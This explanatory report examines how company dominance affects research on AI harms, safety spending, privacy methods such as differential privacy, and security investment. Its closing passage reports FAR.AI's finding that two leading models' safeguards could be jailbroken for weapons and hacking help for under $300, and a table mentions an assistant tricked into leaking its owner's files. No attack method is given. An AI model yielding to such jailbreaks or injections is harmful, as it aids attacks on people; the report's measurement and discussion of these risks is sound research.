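Universities publish more than three times as many papers as companies on harm in everyday use, but these make up only 6% of universities' generative AI papers. Some harms get even less attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 for work on addiction and *deskilling* (the loss of abilities that people stop practising), two harms of heavy chatbot use. They found ten papers on mental health and the effects of AI on users' thinking. They found only two on addiction and none on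 deskilling. Seven leading developers also wrote little about these subjects in the documents they published with their models.

Companies have a financial reason to avoid studying dependence on chatbots, because the cure is to use chatbots less. University researchers don't have this conflict of interest, so something else must be keeping them from studying the problem.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics follow companies' interests, but they also give reasons that would apply without any companies. Software can find a racial slur in a single answer, which gives a researcher a score to report, whereas a student's loss of writing ability takes months and shows up only across hundreds of conversations. Researchers who need to publish regularly will therefore study slurs. Chalkidis and Søgaard say that their list of reasons rests largely on their own impressions, and they point out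 that this kind of deskilling gets plenty of attention in academic work outside the AI conferences. The people who build the systems may never read that work.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers they accepted in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when its share was larger than that of research on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the definitions. Silva used software to sort the papers, with ethics defined as research on harm to people and groups, and safety as research on controlling or securing highly capable systems. The software would therefore have classed a paper about harm to a particular group as ethics almost by definition.

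Ninety-four percent of the safety papers relied on automated scores, which suit problems that a computer can grade. Few papers at these conferences come from companies alone, so university researchers must be using these scores too.

Companies' safety policies are narrow too. Most cover what a company will do if a model becomes able to help with weapons of mass destruction, assist serious hacking or escape control, but have no equivalent rule for discrimination. Silva mentions two exceptions, the policies of the chip designer Nvidia and of Cohere, a smaller developer. A market with more companies might produce more variety of this kind, but two examples are too few to show it.

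#### An older habit

Machine learning researchers ignored social effects before companies became so prominent. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) analyzed 100 of the most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. They read the main sections sentence by sentence and noted the strengths that researchers claimed for their work.

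Nearly all the papers (96%) cited performance as a merit, and 84% cited efficiency. None mentioned justice or the autonomy of the people a system would affect. Only 15% connected the project to a need in society. One paper discussed possible harms, and another mentioned that there might be some.

Over the same decade, the share of these papers with a company author or company funding nearly doubled, to 79%. This growth probably didn't cause researchers to neglect harm, because only two papers in the whole sample mentioned it, so the papers from 2008 and 2009 must have neglected it almost as much as the later ones. Companies joined a field that already judged itself by test scores, and those that sell AI have little reason to change that, since higher scores help sell their products.

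The sample has limits. Birhane and colleagues chose famous papers because these set an example for others, and a random sample might look different. There may also be little to say about society in a mathematical paper on faster training. The latest papers date from 2019, before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work.

### Research that companies don't publish

Companies certainly study some harms carefully without publishing the results. They change their models in response to complaints and to tests by people who try to make the models misbehave, and most of this work never becomes a paper.

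Some other public work is missing from the counts. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which companies describe a new model's risks and tests. In 2025 Anthropic also published a report on criminals who had used its model Claude to commit recruitment fraud and write malicious software. It has a tool, Clio, for studying how people use Claude without exposing individual conversations. Strauss and colleagues object that Clio covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not the businesses that build products on its models.

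The study also found signs that companies were publishing less. The number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which has reportedly held back research for competitive reasons. I wouldn't put much weight on the general fall, because the study's database may have been slow to add recent work. Papers from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington fell too, and in a separate count of preprints, the number written only by company researchers roughly doubled in 2024.

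Companies sometimes have good reason to keep research secret. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on how a model resists attacks can teach attackers how to beat it, so companies probably do more work on robustness than they publish.

Unpublished research on everyday harm is harder to defend. Suppose OpenAI learned which kinds of conversation make people dependent on a chatbot, and changed ChatGPT without publishing the finding. Its users would benefit, but other companies, doctors and regulators would learn nothing, and nobody outside could check whether the change worked. More competition probably wouldn't solve this, because the first company to publish would attract lawsuits and bad headlines while its rivals stayed silent, however many rivals it had.

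### The example of social media

Social media companies have been in this position for longer. Outside scientists depend on them for data, and some of the most important questions are about harm the companies' products may cause.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken research money from them, or written papers with their staff. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the articles. Only 20% of them revealed a tie to readers.

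The articles fell into five subject groups. Research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks had about as many company ties as the average. Research on why people share misinformation had more, and research on platform dynamics, or how a network's structure and design affect what spreads, had few.

Researchers can look for the cause of misinformation in users, by studying people who share false headlines, or in the product, by studying platform design. If companies preferred research that doesn't blame them, we would expect them to favor the first approach. That preference would also explain why they support research on misinformation in social media but neglect it in AI, since users post the false stories on Facebook, but a chatbot may write them itself.

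Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies may have either changed what scientists study or picked scientists who were already interested in users' behaviour. Even if no one changed topic, money and data let the chosen scientists do more. There were nearly twice as many articles on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, although other scientists cited the misinformation articles half as often.

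Ten percent of the authors received 79% of the support. Authors who had published six or more of these articles almost always had company ties. The academic editors who handled the articles had such ties about a third of the time, so independent work often has to be handled by editors with company ties.

The 49% could overstate or understate the companies' influence. One author's joint paper with a Google employee on another subject is enough to count, though it probably influences nothing. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors.

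### What companies do for the public

The strongest counterexample is the prediction of protein structure. Proteins fold into complicated shapes that determine what they do, and biochemists had tried for half a century to predict these shapes. Google DeepMind largely solved the problem, and two of its researchers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington. Chesterman and Loy stress that a company conceived, carried out and paid for DeepMind's work.

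A small firm would have struggled to pay for years of work on a problem with no obvious product at the end. This fits Arrow's idea that a large corporation can afford risky research because it has many other projects, which is one of the better arguments that concentration can improve the choice of problems. But one success doesn't show how often that happens, and few companies have an owner as rich as Google.

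Other company research has also had wide public benefits. Google's researchers first tested the transformer on translation, which helps even people who have never paid Google. Companies publish little in medicine, but their work there has been influential. In the count by Strauss and colleagues, the nine company papers had 1,239 citations in total, while the 53 university papers had 880.

Companies also pay for alignment research that universities couldn't afford, such as training a very large model on human feedback, which takes the model, the computing power and many paid raters. But universities could do some of the research that companies choose. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability, their second-largest category, doesn't need the largest models, so universities are well suited to it. The research that requires a company is the study of what happens in millions of real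 conversations, because only the company has them.

### How much goes to safety?

Strauss and colleagues' figure of one paper in six probably overstates safety's share of the companies' research. A company can share a safety method without losing customers, but it will keep secret the methods that make its model better than a rival's.

Safety's share is lower when measured by staff. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) makes a rough estimate that the people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the count as about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, with around 200 of them at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The employee total presumably includes salespeople and lawyers. If half of the employees were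 researchers and engineers, safety's share of technical staff would be nearly 7%. The count also leaves out people who work on safety part-time, such as an engineer who spends one day a week on it.

The most direct figure is Anthropic's own estimate that safety work used about 6% of the compute it devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). One week at one company may not be typical, and safety research that consists of reading transcripts uses little compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let independent evaluators monitor such numbers from inside the company.

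All of these figures are far below what some people have asked for or promised. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Bengio and other scientists called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years. If a company's compute grew tenfold after such a pledge, the promised amount would be 2% of its total.

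Nobody knows what share of compute should go to safety, but Gan's model gives an idea of how much a larger share would slow capability research. Gan assumes a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute to make its models more capable, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Safety then gets about 9% of research compute, more than Anthropic reported. In the model, research speed changes less than proportionally with compute, so halving the compute for capability research slows it by only about 30%. Moving five percentage points of the laboratory's compute from capability to safety would double the compute for safety and slow capability research by about 5%.

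If that is roughly right, a company well ahead of its rivals could double its safety research at little risk, while a company level with two others might see 5% as the difference between leading and following. Any rule that fixed a share for safety research would also need to define it, and the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell, as happened with human feedback.

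## Does commercial dominance hold back privacy research?

Privacy research in AI is mostly about training and running models in ways that reveal less about the people whose data they use. Large companies have funded much of it, and some of the best methods came from Google, Microsoft and Apple. The companies have been slower to adopt methods that would leave them with less data, partly because personal data costs them very little and they would gain little by doing without it.

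### Why personal data is so cheap

Someone who sends her DNA to a genealogy site also reveals a lot about her brother. The harm to him is a spillover, since neither she nor the site bears it.

In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues work out how this affects prices. In their simplest example, with numbers added, information about any user is worth 100 to a platform. Ana would give up her privacy for 50, but Ben would want at least 300. If neither person's data revealed anything about the other, the platform would buy Ana's data but not Ben's, which is the best outcome.

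Now suppose their data are so alike that either person's reveals the other's. If Ana sells, the platform learns nearly everything about Ben. He then has little privacy left to protect, so he will sell his own data for almost nothing. If Ben sells, the platform hardly needs Ana's data, so she can't charge much either. The platform gets information worth 200 for next to nothing, while Ana and Ben lose privacy worth 350 to them. Society ends up 150 worse off than if nobody had been able to sell.

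People can care about privacy and still hand over their data for free, though some economists take their willingness to do so as evidence that they don't care much. Ben, for example, accepts almost nothing for his data, even though he values his privacy at three times what the platform gains from the data.

The overlap doesn't have to be that strong. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two groups of ten people, one of which values its privacy at slightly less than its information is worth to the platform. If the other group values its privacy at five times what the platform gains, their formula implies that a correlation of about 0.08 between members of the two groups (where 1 means identical) is enough to make the trade a net loss.

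The kind of data matters too. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) includes a case in which consumers' tastes are unrelated, so a company can't learn one person's tastes from other people's data alone. But a person's DNA, address book and location records can reveal a lot about other people.

More competition between platforms doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the model, people benefit from being on the same platform as each other. A rival platform can attract some of them because fewer similar people share data there, and everyone then loses some of that benefit. If the benefit is very large, the threat that all users will leave can restrain a platform, and competition does better than monopoly. The low price appears under both monopoly and competition, so it is mainly a profit effect. Google and Microsoft helped fund this research, which concludes that shutting down a data market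 sometimes makes people better off, so company funding doesn't always produce results that suit the company.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a technical remedy in which an intermediary alters each person's data to remove whatever it reveals about others. A platform has little reason to develop such a tool, because it would be spending money to lose information it now gets for almost nothing.

### Do companies with fewer rivals collect more data?

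Most of the evidence comes from phone apps. An app has to request permission from the phone's operating system before it can read things like contacts or location, and researchers can count these requests.

Kesler, Kummer and Schulte (2020), in *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets*, followed about 1.5 million apps in Google's app store from late 2015 to early 2018. They sorted the apps into several thousand small markets and counted requests for 25 sensitive permissions. Apps in more concentrated markets and apps with larger market shares requested more of these permissions. The pattern held for free apps but not for paid ones, which suggests companies were earning money from the data. In 2016 Google announced eight new app categories, which probably exposed the apps it moved there to more competition. Those apps then requested less data.

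China's crackdown on virtual private networks (VPNs) provides a cleaner test. Many people in China used VPNs, which disguise where a connection leads, to reach blocked foreign apps. The government restricted VPNs in January 2017, and by March 2018 the 49 most popular VPN apps had all disappeared from Apple's Chinese store. Chinese chat and news apps therefore lost foreign competitors, while banking and weather apps had none to begin with.

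Wang (2026), in *Competition and Privacy*, compared the two groups using the installation files of 17,001 Android apps. The apps that lost rivals later requested significantly more permissions, including sensitive ones, without becoming more complex. Wang concludes that their developers were trying harder to hold users' attention and earn money from it. Government pressure could also explain the increase, since a government that censors the internet would most want to monitor apps like chat and news.

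These two studies suggest that a lack of competition increases data collection. Others complicate this:

- When Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft took over an app, competing apps innovated less but didn't request more sensitive permissions, according to Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*.
- Wang cites work which found that larger firms collect less sensitive data than smaller ones. A large firm may have more of a reputation to lose, and it may also face strong rivals.
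- The companies that track people across websites pose a different problem. One tracker on every site can build a very full profile, but some people may prefer that to fifty trackers that each know a little. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) therefore declines to assume that concentration is worse for privacy.

Privacy law can also cause concentration. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 leading websites around the time the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. But they were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, though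 the law's effect lasted among advertising suppliers. Data sharing and concentration can therefore move in opposite directions, and a simple comparison of markets may not show this.

None of these studies covers chatbots, where companies compete hard and still collect a lot of user data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, compare the policies of four leading developers. Anthropic's written policy was the strictest, because it trained its models only on conversations that users chose to submit. In September 2025 it began to use consumers' conversations unless they opted out, and it extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who didn't. OpenAI, Google and xAI already collected conversations by default. Competition may even have encouraged this collection, because conversations help a company improve its model.

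Having many AI companies to choose from helps only customers who can tell which one treats their data better. Business customers got much better terms than consumers. Developers generally promise not to train on business customers' data, and some agree not to store it at all. A bank can read a contract, negotiate and move to a competitor, while a person using a free chatbot may not know that rating an answer lets the company keep the whole conversation.

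### Research that makes people easier to watch

Some AI research reduces privacy. In 2025 Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study in *Nature* of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They examined more than 19,000 papers from a long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents, and most of this work focused on detecting people, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*. In a random sample of 100 documents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans (Nature Asia, 2025). The papers often call people "objects", so a method described as tracking objects may track people.

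About five times as many papers led to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Part of this rise must come from the growth of the field. The definition of human data is also broad. Software that spots a child in front of a car extracts data about a person, but few would object to it.

The study links university research to commercial surveillance, but that doesn't mean companies set the direction of the research. Armies and police forces wanted the same technology, and two governments paid for face recognition data alongside Microsoft. In a statement from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane suggests that researchers could refuse to work on surveillance or protest against it, which assumes they have some say in what they study. Still, police forces, shops and carmakers would probably be interested in better person detection, while it is much harder to name a buyer for a method that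 stops cameras from recognising people.

### Which privacy risks get studied

Mireshghallah and Li collected 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by the kind of risk each could help with.

| Risk | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats its training data | A chatbot recites a private email it was trained on | 48.4% |
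| Conversations get out through the company | A hacker, a confusing "share" button or a court order exposes users' chats | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal facts | A chatbot works out where someone took a photo | 5.8% |
| An AI agent leaks data it handles | A stranger tricks an assistant into sending out its owner's files | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts | A search finds the pet's name that unlocks someone's account | 0.2% |

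The last row represents only about three papers in ten years. Mireshghallah and Li think the first row gets too much attention. Models rarely repeat text word for word unless the text appeared several times in their main training data. The danger is greater when companies train a model further on smaller collections, which often include users' conversations.

The second row includes many papers, but most are about ways to avoid storing data in one place. Few deal with the ordinary reasons chats leak, such as users giving consent without realising it. In 2025, for example, more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok became searchable online after users pressed a share button.

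Mireshghallah and Li attribute this pattern to research communities, not companies. These communities have formed around a few techniques, each with its own established problems. Machine learning conferences are the narrowest, with 4.4% of their privacy papers on the last three risks, compared with 13.4% at security conferences and 20% at language conferences. But companies helped to start some of these communities. Google researchers introduced the standard way of training neural networks with differential privacy in 2016 and federated learning, which trains a model on people's devices, in 2017.

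The shares probably overstate the current neglect, because few people used AI agents before 2023 and a ten-year average understates recent interest in them. The language model that sorted the papers could also make mistakes, though it agreed with a human on 96% of a sample of 50.

### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system outputs. Four researchers, two of whom worked at Microsoft, introduced it in 2006. Suppose D and D′ are two collections of data that differ only in one person's record, and M is the system that processes them. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

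Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability of getting one of those outputs when the system uses D, and the right side limits it using the probability under D′. Here ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. When both are zero, the person's record makes no difference to the output probabilities. A larger ε allows the record to make more of a difference.

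A survey about an embarrassing habit shows how this works. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the habit says "yes" three quarters of the time, and someone without it says "yes" a quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure about any one person, since anyone who said "yes" may have tossed tails and then heads.

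The researcher can still estimate the total. If 30% of people have the habit, about 40% will say "yes", since a quarter of everyone says it by chance and half of the 30% say it because it is true. The researcher can work backwards from 40% to get 30%. The estimate will typically be off by about three percentage points with 1,000 people and a tenth of a point with a million.

With differential privacy, a firm with a million users can protect each of them and still get useful answers from their data, while a firm with a thousand has to choose between the two. Apple uses a version of this technique to find out which emoji are popular without learning which ones a particular person types.

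### What private training costs

Training a language model this way is harder. Ordinary training calculates how each example should change the model's parameters and applies the changes in batches. The private method also limits how much any one example can contribute, then adds random noise to the batch's total. The noise hides individual examples, and a large batch keeps the noise small relative to what the examples have in common.

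Google used differential privacy to train *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion parameters that anyone can download. Each batch held about 518,000 passages, and training used 2,048 of Google's own AI chips, a scale few universities could match. The privacy budget (ε) was at most 2, with a δ of about one in nine billion.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain passage was in the training data. With a budget of 2, studying the model could multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which would raise their confidence to 88%. With a budget of 0.1 the maximum would be about 52%, and with a budget of 10 it would be almost 100%.

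The guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens, but a person may appear in many passages. The budgets add up, so ten passages about the same person have a combined budget of 20, which allows a ratio of nearly 500 million and gives no real protection. The guarantee would protect someone discussed on hundreds of web pages much less than someone whose address appears once.

VaultGemma did well on privacy in practice. When its developers gave it the openings of about a million passages from its training data, they didn't detect it completing any of them from memory. They did detect some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model, although the newer of these memorised less, even without differential privacy.

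Privacy protection lowers VaultGemma's scores. The table compares them with those of Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and of the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | no score |
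| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest on trivia, which makes sense because private training limits how much a model can learn from any one document, making it hard to learn facts that appear in only a few documents as well as secrets. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also finds that VaultGemma gets more facts wrong than Gemma 3. On AI topics, 43% of VaultGemma's claims were factual on average, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2.

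Privacy accounts for only part of the gap. VaultGemma used an older design and training recipe than Gemma 3, so a private model built with the newer ones might narrow it. Even so, the leading companies' models are usually months apart, and none of these companies could sell a general chatbot that was years behind. Competition therefore discourages them from using this method. A company without close rivals could accept a weaker model, but its customers would put less pressure on it to protect their privacy.

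### Methods that keep data from the company itself

Differential privacy in training protects people from whoever uses the finished model, but the company still holds all the original data. Two other methods limit what the company sees, and large firms have deployed both.

*Federated learning* trains a model where the data is stored. A phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on what its owner has typed, and sends back only the resulting changes. A server averages the changes from thousands of phones and updates the model with the result. Google uses this method for the predictions in its phone keyboard. The changes can still reveal something about a user, so Google also adds noise.

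Private cloud processing is for requests that a phone can't handle alone. Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. The phone encrypts a request and sends it to Apple's servers. Apple designed these servers to delete the request after answering it and to prevent its own staff from reading it. Apple lets outside experts inspect the server software. Google announced a similar service in 2025.

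Federated learning and private cloud processing are the strongest evidence that concentration can help privacy research. Many small companies competing with each other would probably not have built them, because federated learning needs a huge number of phones, and private cloud processing needs a company that controls the phone, the server and often the chips in both.

If the replacement effect were the main reason companies neglect privacy research, those that earn money from personal data would avoid methods that work without it. Apple's interest in privacy fits this theory because it earns most of its money from devices. But Google relies on advertising revenue and developed federated learning anyway, which counts against the theory. However, the method still lets Google learn from what people type.

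### Protecting data or collecting less

The main methods differ in whom they protect people from.

| Method | Who can't see the data | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and encrypted storage | Outsiders | Everything |
| Differential privacy in training | People who question the finished model | All the original data |
| Federated learning | Outsiders and, mostly, the company | A model that has learned from the data |
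| Private cloud processing | Outsiders and the company's staff | Little or nothing from the request |
| Not collecting, or deleting quickly | Everyone | Little or nothing |

The law professor Ari Ezra Waldman interviewed scores of technology workers and read internal company documents for *Industry Unbound* (2021), which explains why companies tend toward the top of this list. In his account, companies limit their privacy staff through the way they organise the work, and rarely by forbidding anything. Lawyers and compliance officers write notices and keep records, often after engineers have already designed the product. The engineers learn to think of privacy as keeping data secure, so few people are in a position to ask whether the company needs the data at all. Staff who care about privacy end up helping the company collect data legally.

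Waldman's evidence comes from people who agreed to talk, and he gathered it before chatbots became popular. It covers product teams more than research laboratories, and it doesn't show that small companies behave differently. But it helps explain how a company can employ excellent privacy researchers and still release products that reflect little of their work.

There is a lot of research on collecting less data. Many of the 43.6% of papers in the second row of the earlier table are about keeping data off central servers. The companies that run the most popular chatbots have mostly not adopted these methods, and they have some good reasons. Computing on encrypted data, for example, would let a chatbot answer a question without decrypting it, but it can be too slow to use. A company that can't see conversations also can't notice that someone is planning an attack. Anthropic keeps messages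 for up to two years if its safety filters flag them.

Other options require far fewer resources. Mireshghallah and Li describe Rescriber, a browser extension that uses a small model on the user's computer to find personal details in a message so the user can remove them before sending it. Rescriber found these details about as well as a leading commercial model. Deleting old conversations sooner requires hardly any research. A lack of reasons to use such methods therefore seems to hold back chatbot privacy more than a lack of methods does.

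### When a company sells its users' conversations

Some of Character.AI's companion chatbots presented themselves as therapists or doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its business on 1 December. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarizes the California attorney general's objection to the sale. According to that summary, the sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

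Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to step in (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The opening deal was for $10 million and placed no privacy limits on the buyer (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The only publicly named bidder was formed a day before the company chose it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

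Even if a buyer wanted only the data, the $10 million opening price is less than 50 cents per US account. Most people would probably want far more than that to let a stranger read what they had told a therapist, even an imaginary one. Acemoglu and colleagues describe this kind of gap between price and harm, although here users had no chance to name a price.

Character.AI was never a dominant firm, and its small size put its users' records at greater risk. Companies without large profits are more likely to fail, and a failed company's creditors have a claim on whatever it can sell, which can include user records. A market with many small chatbot companies would probably have more of these sales, though a dominant company that buys a failed rival can add the rival's records to its own.

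Differential privacy would not have helped Character.AI's users, because it limits what a model reveals, and a buyer would get the conversations themselves. If the company had routinely deleted chats after 30 days, it would have had much less to sell.

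## Do AI companies invest too little in security?

The complaint that AI companies neglect security can mean that they guard their own systems badly, leaving users' conversations and the models themselves open to theft. It can also mean that they do too little research on making AI resistant to attacks, such as attempts to trick it into helping with crimes. Or it can mean that they do too little to secure the software everyone uses, where their AI may be able to find vulnerabilities.

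A company has a reason to prevent break-ins to its own systems because it suffers the harm, but no one company has a particular reason to fix a security flaw in a free program that thousands of firms use.

### What protection is worth to the firm that pays for it

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, worked out how much a firm should spend on protecting its information. In their model, v is the probability of a breach if the firm spends nothing more, L is what a breach would cost the firm, z is the extra spending, and S(z, v) is the probability that remains afterwards. The firm chooses z to get the largest value of

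[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The net benefit of security spending is the expected loss the firm avoids minus the amount it spends. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of a breach that would cost it $100 million, so its expected loss is $20 million. Spending $5 million on security would halve the chance, $10 million would cut it to a third of the original, and $15 million to a quarter. The first $5 million reduces the expected loss by $10 million. The next $5 million reduces it by only $3.3 million, so the firm stops at $5 million.

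Suppose a breach would also cost other people $400 million, because criminals would use the stolen records or model against them. If we count everyone's losses, the best amount to spend on security is $17.4 million.

| Spending on security | Chance of a breach | Firm's spending plus its expected loss | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $20 million | $100 million |
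| $5 million | 10% | $15 million | $55 million |
| $17.4 million | 4.5% | $21.8 million | $39.7 million |

A careful, well-run firm will choose the middle row, even though society would be about $15 million better off with the last one.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a firm should never spend more than vL/e on security, or about 37% of its expected loss. This limit holds for any function S in two broad families, however well or badly security works. In the example, the limit is $7.4 million for the firm and $36.8 million for society.

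In one of the two families, each extra million removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. If that percentage is high, a small sum removes nearly all the risk, so spending more isn't worthwhile. If it is very low, security isn't worth buying. The firm should spend the most, $7.4 million, when each million removes about 13% of the remaining risk. That cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to 7.4%. At any other percentage it should spend less, so 37% is a ceiling and would be a poor target.

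Mathematicians have since extended the limit to many other forms of S, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* also cites cases in which it fails. It can fail when security does nothing until it is complete. If a firm expects to lose $20 million, and a $15 million rebuild of its network would remove all the risk but give no protection until it was finished, the firm should pay for the rebuild. It costs 75% of the expected loss, but that is still less than the loss itself. Protecting an AI model from theft may be like this, since a thief needs only one way in.

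The model also leaves out the attacker's response. If a determined thief who fails at one laboratory moves on to the next, part of each laboratory's spending only shifts the attack to someone else, and firms could spend too much from society's point of view. With untargeted attacks that spread from one victim to another, firms could instead spend too little, because each firm's protection also protects other firms.

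Most economists who have looked at the question worry about too little spending. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that private firms may rationally underinvest because some of the harm falls on outsiders. A Bank of Canada model, *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, adds a second cause. Clients can't see how much a firm spends on security, so firms have trouble winning customers by spending more. In that model, the problem goes away if the law makes firms pay for their clients' losses. In the earlier example, this would raise the firm's own loss from $100 million toward $500 million.

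An AI laboratory's own loss from the theft of a model may be fairly small. Rivals usually catch up within months, so a thief gets a product that will soon be out of date. But the people a thief attacks with the model would suffer just as much, even if rivals had caught up. Most of the loss, L in Gordon and Loeb's model, therefore falls on people outside the laboratory. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, argues that private companies have neither the expertise nor the commercial incentive to manage risks to national security. A large firm does bear more of the harm its users suffer, but the victims of a stolen model may not use anything the firm sells.

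### Do rivals make firms fix flaws faster?

No company can avoid every security flaw, so one sign of its effort is how quickly it releases a patch, or correction, once a flaw is found. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several software makers shared. How long a company took to release a patch depended on how many competitors had the same flaw and how many companies in other markets did. A likely reason for the second effect is that one company's patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against everyone who hasn't fixed it yet.

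Nandkumar and colleagues found that more competition went with better quality in data from 2000 to 2003. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied 586 flaws in web browsers between 2007 and 2016. Companies patched faster when the market was more concentrated, but a very dominant company patched more slowly. Nandkumar and colleagues measured competition by counting the companies that shared a flaw, whereas Jo measured concentration within a single market.

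Jo explains the pattern with a model of a free product that earns money from its users' traffic. If every user will choose some browser and cares only about security, each company's level of security is

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

Here n is the number of companies, B is the share of users who will never switch, a is the revenue from each user and φ reflects the cost of security. If we set each company's security at 100 when there are two companies, it is 94 with three, 80 with five and 60 with ten, because each company has less to gain from improving in a crowded market. With only one company it is zero, because its users have nowhere else to go. Loyal users also reduce security. If half of all users would never switch, every company's security falls by 29%.

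Free chatbots resemble browsers in some ways, and under this model a market with three strong laboratories and customers who readily switch products would be close to ideal. But the model assumes that users can tell which product is more secure. If they can't, companies gain nothing from spending more on security, however concentrated the market is. Patch speed is also a limited measure, because it doesn't show how many flaws a product had at launch.

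The number of bugs in a product may also depend on competition. In *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), a monopolist releases software with fewer bugs, but later than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one with the more valuable product launches earlier and with more bugs, then invests more in patching. Customers may prefer this because they get the product sooner.

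Launching a product first and repairing it later works only if a patch can undo the damage. OpenAI can update a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but nobody can take back a stolen model. If competition encourages laboratories to work this way, it does the most harm where the damage cannot be repaired, as with model theft.

### What outside testers have found

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to *jailbreak* (get past the safeguards of) each of four leading models and reliably obtain help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The press release, *FAR.AI Launches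 AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a hundredfold gap between companies.

Google is far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI, so a lack of money can't explain its result. A lack of knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, because FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that some of these companies already run in their own products. Racing might explain the gap if Google and xAI believed they were further behind, but four models are too few to test that.

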